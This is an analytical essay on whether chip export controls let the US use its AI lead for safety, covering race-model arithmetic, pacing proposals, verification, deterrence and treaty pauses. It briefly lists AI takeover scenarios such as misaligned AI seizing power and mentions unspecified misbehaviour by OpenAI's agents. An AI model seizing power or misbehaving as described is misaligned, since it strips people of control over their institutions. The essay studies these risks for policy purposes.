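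Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the promise early, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the risks are greatest in a tight race, when fear of the other side makes everyone abandon caution, and that a healthy lead would let the US "cash in" parts of it for extra alignment work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) replied that this assumes Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead that way. They thought the Trump administration had shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

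### The commitment problem

In game theory, a promise is credible if the people who hear it expect that keeping it will be rational for the speaker when the time comes. A promise to slow down later is hard to make credible because slowing down may not be rational by then.

Suppose the US is six months ahead of China in AI and promises to pause for six months once it is 18 months ahead. When it gets there, pausing would cut the lead to 12 months, while continuing might extend it to 24, because AI increasingly helps to build AI. The fear of China that justified extending the lead from six months to 18 would equally justify extending it to 24. The US might therefore break its promise even if it made it sincerely.

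Western safety advocates have to worry about whether the promise can be believed, because they support the controls now and get the slowdown later, if at all. Beijing's view matters too, because if Chinese leaders expect the Americans to keep racing, they have more reason to spend heavily on chips, tolerate smuggling and steal models, all of which shorten the American lead.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied a related promise, that the US would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. They describe two obstacles that also apply to a promise to slow down. First, power shifts, so a penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a government or company that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Second, leaders and their aims change. Biden's executive order on AI safety, for example, lasted less than 15 months.

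Beijing cannot tell from the controls alone whether Washington wants a lead for the sake of safety or of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as acting mainly to get there before anyone else. They point out that a country with this aim will try to slow its competitors and will avoid anything that slows its own developers. Beijing would therefore have to judge Washington's aim by how it treats American companies.

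Still, a leading country that expects unsafe AI to kill its own citizens has a selfish reason to slow down, and nobody needs to enforce its promise to do what it already wants to do. Whether it wants to slow down depends largely on how it weighs the danger against the value of being further ahead, and on what its rival would do if it slowed.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has three main quantities:

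- **Capability** (c) is how good a team is at building AI.
- **Safety level** (s) is how many precautions it takes, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- **Enmity** (e) is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, since precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

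If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader settles on this level of safety:

s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

Here Δ is the gap in capability between the leader and the team in second place.

The formula comes from the follower's choice. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower does better by overtaking when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore raises its own safety no higher than Δ/e, so that the follower has no reason to take the risk of overtaking.

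Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of what complete precautions require. If complete precautions took 30 months, a figure chosen only for illustration, a six-month lead would be 0.2. With enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety level would be 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 60 percent. The example is useful for showing how that chance changes, not as a forecast.

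Let chip controls double the lead to 12 months, or 0.4, and leave enmity where it was. Safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. This is just what supporters of the controls hope for. The result is less happy if the controls also make the follower more hostile:

| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 (6 months) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
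| Lead doubles, enmity unchanged | 0.4 (12 months) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Lead doubles, enmity rises by 60% | 0.4 (12 months) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Lead doubles, enmity doubles | 0.4 (12 months) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Lead grows by half, enmity doubles | 0.3 (9 months) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |

Denial makes the leader more careful if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity. If enmity grows by a larger percentage, the leader becomes less careful despite its larger lead.

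Armstrong and his co-authors gave every team the same enmity, but only the follower's appears in the calculation above. For the US and China, the relevant enmity is therefore how much Beijing would mind an American success. There is reason to think the controls increase it. Bauschard (2026) warned in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". The controls have not yet produced a long lead, so the last row of the table is plausible.

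But nobody has measured Beijing's enmity, and it may already have been high before the controls. If it was 0.9, it could rise by only a ninth before reaching the model's maximum of 1, and a lead that grew by more than a ninth would make the leader more careful. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer who compared Anthropic's control of advanced AI to Hitler getting the bomb first, sounds as if his enmity is close to 1. In this model, people who think the rivalry is already as bitter as it can be have a better case for controls than people who think the two countries could still get along.

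### The assumptions that decide the result

The result depends on who is in second place. If OpenAI is one month behind Anthropic, the gap that matters to Anthropic is about 0.03, and chip controls don't change it. With enmity at 0.5, Anthropic's safety level would be about 0.07 however far behind China was. American companies may mind each other's success less than that, but even with enmity at 0.1 the safety level would be 0.33, which is below the 0.4 in the first row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. With enmity at its maximum and capabilities spread over a range of 0.5, their formula gives an 83 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 92 percent for five. A law that held all American companies to the same pace would work much like a merger. The American lead over China would be the relevant gap only if such a law or a merger were in place.

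The safety level also depends on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the safety level is μ/(en), where μ is the range of possible capabilities, e is the hostility between teams, and n is the number of teams. The lead doesn't appear in this formula, so controls that made China more hostile would only reduce safety. Public test scores make the version of the model in which capabilities are known more realistic for the US and China, although companies on both sides have AI models they haven't released.

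The assumption most favourable to the buying-time argument is that, in the model, a team gets the same prize however narrowly it wins. The leader then has no use for its lead except to spend all of it on safety, so the assumption removes the commitment problem.

A leader may have a reason to break its promise to spend its lead on safety if finishing further ahead is worth more. Suppose that finishing 0.1 further ahead makes success worth 20 percent more, and that the follower's safety is fixed. A leader with a 12-month lead and a safety level of 0.8 has an expected payoff of 0.8. If it cuts its safety to 0.7 and keeps the extra margin, its payoff rises to 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, so it would make the cut. With the original six-month lead, cutting safety from 0.4 to 0.3 would lower the payoff from 0.4 to 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, so the leader would not. A leader could therefore honestly promise, while six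 months ahead, to spend its whole lead on safety, and then change its mind when it is 12 months ahead.

It would not go all the way back to 0.4, so in this example it breaks only part of the promise. The size of that part depends on how much it values the margin. Trump's refusal of 90 days of testing suggests that he valued the margin a good deal.

The model also assumes that the follower can respond only by racing. A real government that feared an American victory could sabotage data centres or move against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If China were more likely to do such things the further it fell behind, the table would make denial look safer than it is.

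### Forethought's case that the US can afford to slow down

A promise is easier to believe when keeping it requires little sacrifice. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that this is true of a US promise to pace AI development. Pacing could mean, for example, capping the compute that companies use for frontier research while they go on selling and using AI. Parrack, who works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that pacing is a good idea on safety grounds and examines whether the US would lose its advantage over China by doing it.

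The core of the argument is that the US lead in compute matters more than its lead in research. The US is a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much compute as China. Other estimates of the compute ratio are close. In November, Dan Wang put it at roughly seven in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. A year earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put it at ten and estimated that this amounted to a lead of one or two years.

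American companies divide their country's compute among themselves, and Parrack estimates that a leading one has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips bring diminishing returns because researchers can't run every experiment at once. If both companies' models were equally good, 3.5 times the compute might mean about 1.9 times the research speed, roughly the square root of 3.5. An American company could therefore give up some of its lead for safety and then match its rival's pace with under a third of its own chips. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company, keep pulling ahead, and put the rest into safety and security.

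Parrack adds that a company working at a steadier pace might finish just as soon if it avoided the kind of trouble OpenAI had in 2026. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. A slower company would also have time to protect its models from foreign spies.

Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and an American laboratory used the same amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. That figure seems to count only one American laboratory. If four did so, the ratio would be 14, which hardly changes the argument.

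Parrack considers three ways in which the plan could go wrong:

1. China might pool its compute while American companies could not.
2. Export controls might fail during the slowdown.
3. The US might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling is the least worrying of these by Parrack's figures, because each leading American company could match half of China's total compute with a small fraction of its own. For example, a company with a quarter of American compute would need 22 percent of its own compute to do so.

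An accidental loss also looks recoverable. A company working 1.9 times as fast would regain an entire seven-month lead in about eight months. But by the same arithmetic, the US should have been adding almost 11 months to its lead every year, and it hasn't. Parrack could reply that compute has only recently begun to increase research speed this much, as AI took over more of the work. Copying probably also helps explain why the lead hasn't grown as the arithmetic predicts.

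A slowdown may use up less of a lead than it seems to. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of verified restraint between the US and China, concludes that a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead in months would suggest, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. But a leader that progresses more slowly than the follower does through its own research will eventually fall behind, unless it reaches the finish first.

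The failure of export controls would do the most damage. If the American advantage in compute fell from nine times to three, and each company's advantage shrank in proportion, the advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.08. Regaining seven months of lead would then take more than seven years. In Parrack's account, pacing therefore depends on the controls, so anyone persuaded by it has a reason to want them enforced.

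That strengthens the claim that a leader can slow down, but it is much weaker evidence that the leader will. The US already had most of this advantage in compute when Trump refused the 90 days and when Anthropic doubled its pace. The plan could also fail to reassure Beijing, which would see the US calling itself cautious while pulling further ahead and preparing to outnumber Chinese AI nine to one. In the race model, this corresponds to a longer lead and higher enmity.

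### The philosophical case against racing

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against the racer's own interest. If they are right, a leader that understood this would slow down even if it had not promised to.

They begin with the game that advocates of racing have in mind. Two countries each get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better whatever the other side does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off holding back but neither does. A promise not to race is worthless in this game, because each side would break its own promise and expects the other to do the same.

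Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs leave out most of the cost of racing. They list five kinds of catastrophe that it makes more likely:

- Misaligned AI takes power from people.
- A person or group uses well-aligned AI to dominate everyone else.
- A country attacks a rival before the rival's AI is finished.
- One disruption follows another until societies can no longer recover.
- Competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until they have lost control of their institutions.

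These dangers rest on different assumptions, so an argument against one leaves the others standing. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination.

Suppose, for illustration, that the added danger takes 1.5 off every payoff from racing. A country that races alone now gets 2.5, and each gets 0.5 if both race. Holding back is now better if the other side holds back (3 rather than 2.5), but racing is still better if the other side races (0.5 rather than 0). A promise matters a great deal in this game, because a country that believes its rival will hold back wants to hold back too. That fits their conclusion that racing might make sense if the opponent were certain to race, but that nobody can be certain of this, and that each country can influence what the other does.

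Rendall and colleagues see three risks in an AI race today: that the US loses it, that it starts a war, and that people lose control of AI. They don't think China is obviously racing to superintelligence, and they take the sale of H200 chips as a sign that Washington hasn't raced consistently either. But China might feel it had to start racing if Americans kept saying that a race was on.

Their reading of China is open to doubt, since a government that was racing might keep quiet about it, and Liu Shengyu wrote that he had no choice but to join the arms race. A bigger problem is that the philosophical case may not predict what a leader will do, because the 1.5 counts only if officials believe in it. A White House adviser who calls imminent general intelligence a distraction subtracts nothing, so the original game still applies to that adviser.

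The promise also covers little of the list of catastrophes, because extra time for alignment mainly reduces the risk from misaligned AI. A long American lead could make a preventive attack more likely, and perfectly aligned AI would be more useful than misaligned AI to someone who wanted to dominate the world.

### Binding law

Congress could make the promise more believable by turning it into law before the lead grows. The law could cap research on capabilities at every American company once models passed some threshold. Congress can repeal a law, but that takes votes in both chambers, whereas Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with rules at home and then extending them abroad.

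The size of the penalty matters because of the shift in power that Patell and Guest describe. A company that expected AI to earn it a trillion dollars would pay a billion-dollar fine and carry on, so the law would have to let officials stop a training run.

Politicians also keep promises because voters punish those who break them. Patell and Guest doubt that this would protect a promise to a foreign adversary, because Americans might not mind their government breaking one if they benefited. Voters are more likely to punish a broken promise to slow AI, because many Americans want AI slowed for their own sake. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

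### Outside verification

A law works only if compliance can be checked. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent. The share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

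This proposal would turn the promise "we will use the lead for safety" into a numerical target, so somebody could catch a company that missed it. But the company would still own the chips and could move them back to capabilities research, so auditors would have to check often enough to notice in time. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses the same danger between countries, where one party to a pause breaks it and uses the compute it already has to race ahead.

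Beijing would be harder to convince than Congress. Patell and Guest note that a rival has to believe both what it is told about the AI systems it knows of and that no others exist. To rule out secret data centres, inspectors might have to track large amounts of compute all over the US. It may be wiser to publish how companies divide their compute than how well their unreleased models score on tests, because in the race model, when enmity is at its maximum, the outcome is worse if rivals know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

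A delay can be genuine and verified and still do harm. *Agreements Have a Clock* simulates a leader that slows down while the follower races. Two rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a lag on the models used in research, make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but increase the danger for the world as a whole. Both rules slow the leader late, when AI is already very capable and the follower can catch up. Floors on compute spread the delay more evenly over time. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a mild version of the lag.

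### Controls that ease

The US could also offer to relax the controls in stages if China accepted safety terms, such as inspections or limits on training. This would give away part of the US lead, so a country that wanted dominance would be much more reluctant to offer it than one that wanted safety. The offer would therefore give Beijing evidence about US motives that the controls alone cannot.

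Washington's record makes such a promise harder to believe, since it has already eased controls for money and bargained over them in trade talks. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between dealing with China transactionally and enforcing the controls firmly, and considers a middle path more likely. On that path, Beijing might reasonably hope to get the chips in exchange for money or soybean purchases, without accepting inspections. Beijing might not want the chips much anyway, since it has held back most of the H200s it was allowed to buy.

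The offer would also need an end point. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Anthropic expects talks on safety to go best if the US has defended its advantage in compute, but the US would eventually have to give up part of that advantage. It could start with rented compute, because an American company can cut off a customer who breaks the terms but can't take back a chip that is already in China.

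All this tests China's conduct, but the promise in doubt is America's. Patell and Guest discuss an arrangement better suited to that promise, in which a country places something valuable in escrow and loses it if it breaks its word. The US could stake its lead in this way if Congress wrote the chip controls to lapse unless auditors certified each year that American companies were keeping to a slower pace. A government that wanted to race would then have to give up the controls or publicly repeal the condition. The drawback is that the penalty would give China access to more chips just when the US had stopped being careful, and China might be no more careful.

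## What Western safety advocates propose

Chinese critics often treat Western safety advocates and the US government as the same party. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry responded to Amodei's September essay as though a chief executive's blog post were White House policy. Yet Trump had shown within days of the post that he was not interested in slowing down. The argument that the US uses its lead to race describes what Washington and the American companies have done, so it can be right about them without applying to an advocate who never counted on the lead.

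The Chinese argument applies to advocates who support chip controls because the US lead would give more time, but not to those who want both countries to stop together. Most proposals can be classified by whether they support denying China compute, whether they restrict how the US uses its lead, and whether they give China a role.

### Amodei's steps and principles

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the same access as an employee, which Anthropic agreed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government help, because antitrust law may forbid competitors to slow down together. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and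 safeguard each model and letting outsiders confirm that this has been done, rather than halting training.

Amodei supports compute denial. When he restated the plan in November, he described the last step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

The September essay also sets a maximum for how much American companies should slow down, but no minimum. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the essay's rule that American pacing should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, since Chinese projects that had not slowed down would otherwise pull ahead. With a seven-month lead, American companies could slow down by up to seven months, but they would also comply if they slowed down by only a week. A longer lead would allow them to slow down more without requiring it.

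The November principles for legislation supply a minimum. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and they have five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when training or internal use begins, as well as at release.
- The government, or testers it licenses, would examine frontier models and could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
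- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help to build the next one.
- An agency would block models that passed a threshold of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that the testing and the thresholds together come close to a licence to train. Biden's order included nothing similar. The Chinese reply is strong because the US has no such law, and by proposing one Amodei has answered it on paper.

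The waiting period would slow companies more as the danger grew. If a new model made researchers 20 percent faster, a company that spent 90 days with the old model would lose about 15 days of work, measured at the new speed. If the new model doubled their speed, it would lose 45 days. A fixed wait would therefore have little effect now but a large one if AI starts doing most of the research.

The thresholds are harder to judge. In September Amodei suggested either capping the compute that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models whose capabilities had outpaced their safeguards. He now prefers the block because it rewards companies for making their models safer. An auditor could check a compute cap by counting chips, but deciding whether safety has kept up with capability takes judgement, and companies will dispute the decision.

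The September maximum and the November minimum could also conflict. If the agency blocked a model, the repair took a year, and China was seven months behind, the November thresholds would keep the model blocked for the full year, while the September rule would let the company resume after seven months. Amodei would avoid this by lengthening the lead, which makes the safety part of his plan depend on how well the chip controls work.

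There is already some evidence that Washington can make companies wait. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models, with few rules. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that the model had abilities like those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Amodei asks for a defined process so that such decisions are not arbitrary or secret. A legal process could also make the wait depend on alignment, which was not obviously a factor in these decisions.

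In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive called for a slowdown. In his newsletter, he adds that banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can punish them, while Anthropic's evaluators had no such force behind them. This was a good objection to the first step of the September plan, but it is weaker against the November principles, which would give the government power to stop a training run.

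It applies better to OpenAI. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and disclosed that the company had paused training its most capable models in September. By Parekh's reading, they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Anthropic's new measures have a similar weakness. They include a pause in the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but according to Parekh's earlier instalment, Amodei calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

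China's part in the plan is small. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI for biological terrorism. Shultz also objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers are careless about alignment, and that American companies are not "carefully preventing" such risks. The second objection is fair, since OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. There is some evidence for Amodei's view of Chinese developers, because few of them publish safety tests, though a company can test its models without publishing the results.

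### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints it with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

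The letter's signatories use the same phrase as supporters of chip controls, but they would get the time differently. In the buying-time argument, the leader slows down because it is far enough ahead to do so. The signatories want everyone to slow down together, so nobody needs a lead, and they do not mention chips or export controls.

The advocates also concede much of the Chinese case. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, explained his signature by writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ma Jihua, the telecoms expert quoted in the Global Times, predicted the same thing. Gao concluded that the companies and countries had to coordinate, whereas the Global Times treated American calls for a slowdown as a pretext.

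Most employees at the AI companies did not sign the letter. A tally quoted by Mowshowitz, which takes the companies' headcounts from LinkedIn, puts the signatories at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. But the signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was notably absent.

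Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the letter's wording much too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, somebody would close it immediately. He has a point about what the letter requires, because a signatory can go back to building a stronger model right after signing. Mowshowitz replies that a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures, and that preparing for a slowdown is worthwhile even for people who think it is too early for one.

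Dean Ball, a signatory at OpenAI, thought the US and China would be enough to begin with. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing at their September dialogue. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in the same month instead called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, because the technology was likely to move faster than legislation.

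None of this has yet changed the pace of AI development. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht says that companies first have to agree on what counts as paced development, then on how to check it, and that the government has to turn the agreement into law so that nobody defects. Singer adds that the science of verification is young and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

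### Deterrence and leverage

Two other plans give China a larger role. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter the race through "mutual assured AI malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published it in March 2025.

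The deterrence relies on the threat of sabotage. If one country seems close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival first spies on the project, then quietly damages its training runs, then attacks its power supply or computer systems, and as a last resort bombs its data centres. Each government knows the others can do this, so none of them tries to gain dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted governments to track advanced chips as they track the material for nuclear weapons, chiefly to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states, and wanted the US to make more chips at home.

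This plan relies on the threat from a rival to restrain the leader, rather than on any promise or law. The Chinese objection that the US will race if it can therefore has little force against the plan, which assumes the same of every great power. The plan could fail if China did not recognise when to act, since the decisive progress might be a better algorithm that no satellite can see. It could also fail if the US gained a very long lead and its AI became good enough at cyber defence to protect the data centres.

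In their October essay, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want the US to be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to negotiate a mutual slowdown. They favor a deal because they expect China to refuse permanent second place. It would also bind American developers, but only once both sides had signed it.

A threat of this kind gets weaker as Washington carries it out. Once BIS restricted rented compute in November, Washington could no longer threaten to do so. It can still offer to lift restrictions, but Trump's refusal to "open it up" while the US leads suggests he would rather keep the advantage than trade it for a deal. Some critics of the controls go further, arguing that Washington already had plenty of leverage over China in 2022 and that the controls reduced the trust a deal needs. Salib and Goldstein could answer that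 trust has never been enough on its own, but they would still need an American president who cared more about slowing down than about staying ahead.

### A pause by treaty

PauseAI, an organisation of campaigners and volunteers, wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls it the most extreme group of its kind and quotes its answer to questions about China: "We are primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty." PauseAI adds that China would have to sign.

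MIRI's researchers have outlined what such a treaty might contain. The US and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and banned the most dangerous research. People would keep the AI applications they have now. Because the two governments do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used.

This would limit compute equally in American and Chinese data centres rather than deny it to one side, and China's participation is essential. The coalition might well have to keep chips from countries that refused to join, but it would do so to protect the pause.

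This plan does not depend on an American lead, so the charge that the US wastes its lead does not count against it. A lead may even make the plan harder to carry out, since Trump cited one as his reason for refusing to cooperate, and a country well behind may want to catch up before it agrees to freeze anything.

Neither government wants the treaty. Beijing rejected the September calls to slow down, but Singer thinks this reflected its quarrel with Washington more than a permanent position. Singer also thinks Beijing may change its mind when Chinese companies find catastrophic risks in their own models. If PauseAI or MIRI meanwhile supported American chip controls to gain time, the Chinese argument would apply to that support but not to the treaty.

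### Safety rules that cost five days

In 2025, Alexander supported the chip controls, assumed the US was in a race with China, and asked how much safety rules would reduce the US lead.

The rules he had in mind were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal. He estimated the cost of one part, testing whether models could help to cause mass casualties. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that ran such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a big company, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would raise the cost to about 1 percent of training. He added another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. The total of 2 percent would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to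 about 9.8 times.

The six-month doubling of frontier training compute gives a way to turn this into time:

time lost = 6 months × log₂(factor by which effective compute falls)

A cost of 2 percent comes to about five days. Alexander considered whether his estimate for each rule might be too low by a factor of ten, and whether there might be ten such rules instead of two, though nobody was proposing rules on that scale. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10 percent would multiply the total by 2.6 and cause a delay of a little over eight months, which is longer than a seven-month lead.

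Alexander then compared the rules with chip sales. Citing the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, he wrote that selling China the chips then under discussion could cut the American advantage from at least 10 times to about twice. By the formula above, a fall from 10 to two would shorten the American lead by almost 14 months. A politician who opposes safety rules because of China but supports those sales would therefore be objecting to a five-day loss while accepting one of almost 14 months. He named David Sacks as an example. This is a good argument against defending deregulation as a way to stay ahead of China, and the Chinese critics never mention it.

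Alexander's rules delay companies by only five days, because they require testing and disclosure but no waiting. The US does not need a lead to adopt them, but they also do not make companies use a lead for a year of alignment work. He thought the rules might help the US stay ahead, since SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft. He also thought American caution might strengthen the people in China who argue for safety.

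### Critics of the race itself

Some Western critics think a lead in AI is the wrong goal. In his 2025 essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's school in Shenzhen, wrote that governments had accepted a "Regulation Sacrifice", giving up safety rules in the hope that dominance in AI would make them secure. He thought this failed to achieve its own aims, because AI leads are short, clear rules can help innovation, and unregulated AI makes every country less secure, including the one in the lead.

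As evidence that leads are short, Abiri cited the gap between American and Chinese models' scores, which had shrunk from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. That gap doesn't measure how many months ahead the American models were. His conclusion still holds, though, because a government that gives up its safety rules for a seven-month lead makes a bad trade if it never gets the rules back.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has replied to Anthropic's case for a longer lead. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argued that countries overtook their rivals in past industrial revolutions by spreading new technologies through their economies, more than by inventing them first. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters very little, and the US could slow down without a lead or chip controls. Amodei would answer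 that AI, unlike electricity, is beginning to build its own successors, which could make a small head start grow.

Bauschard challenges that answer by asking why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Someone who expects AI to be that powerful has more reason to fear losing control of it, and so less reason to treat being first as winning.

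These critics are closer to the Chinese position than to Amodei's. The argument that the US uses its lead to race supports their case, but their case does not depend on it. Abiri would want safety rules even if every American company had used the whole lead for alignment work.

### Whether opposing deregulation is an answer

The advocates' best answer to the Chinese reply is that they opposed the deregulation it cites, so it makes no sense to blame them for it. Amodei publicly fought the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI while the administration was pressing for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. Amodei also says that obeying such a law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. Alexander defended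 the state laws as well.

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order, Amodei and Pottinger argued in The Wall Street Journal for "proactive development efforts and strong export controls". The incoming administration could have agreed with them and still revoked the order. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws and chip controls were not enough, but had "felt like all that was possible". That may have been a correct judgement of what Congress would pass, but it also means that for much of the time the controls were in force, Amodei, the main advocate of using a lead for safety, was not pressing for a law strong enough to make companies do so.

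The buying-time argument predicts what happens after the US imposes chip controls, and the prediction fails if companies race, whether or not the argument's supporters objected. Even a perfect record of opposing the race would mostly settle who deserves blame. By December 2026 the US had restricted chips for four years and had just closed the largest legal way around the restrictions. The safety measures in place were disclosure laws in two states, a voluntary accord, and some temporary measures at the companies. Amodei's latest requests are also more developed on chips than on safety. Mowshowitz lists three chip bills that Amodei supports (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), but Amodei's safety principles are still what he calls "an early outline".

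Advocates can reasonably defend asking for chip controls before a safety law. Controls take years to work because a rival's stock of chips falls behind only gradually, while Congress can pass a safety law in weeks if it is frightened enough. If advocates waited for the law before supporting controls, the US might have no lead left to use for safety by the time the law passed.

But a safety law also takes time to work. An agency would need staff, tests and access to judge whether a model's safeguards were adequate for its capabilities, and the Commerce Department did not finish even a reporting rule in the 15 months that Biden's order lasted. Leicht thought in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time. He also warned that the president might use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating a voluntary slowdown.

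The November midterm elections have improved the advocates' chances. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Which proposals the reply hits

| Proposal | Supports compute denial? | Binds how the US uses the lead? | Includes China? | Effect of the reply |
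|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's May 2026 paper | Yes | No | Mainly as a rival | Defeats its safety case |
| Amodei's steps and principles | Yes | Yes, if they become law | In talks, with the controls kept | Weakens it |
| Salib and Goldstein's bargain | As a threat | Yes, if both countries sign | Yes | Weakens it |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Mainly against terrorists and rogue states | Through the threat of sabotage | Yes | Mostly misses |
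| Alexander's low-cost rules | Yes | Only slightly | No | Mostly misses |
| Employees' letter | Not mentioned | Not yet | Through an international effort | Misses |
| Pause by treaty | No, it limits both sides | It needs no lead | Yes | Misses |

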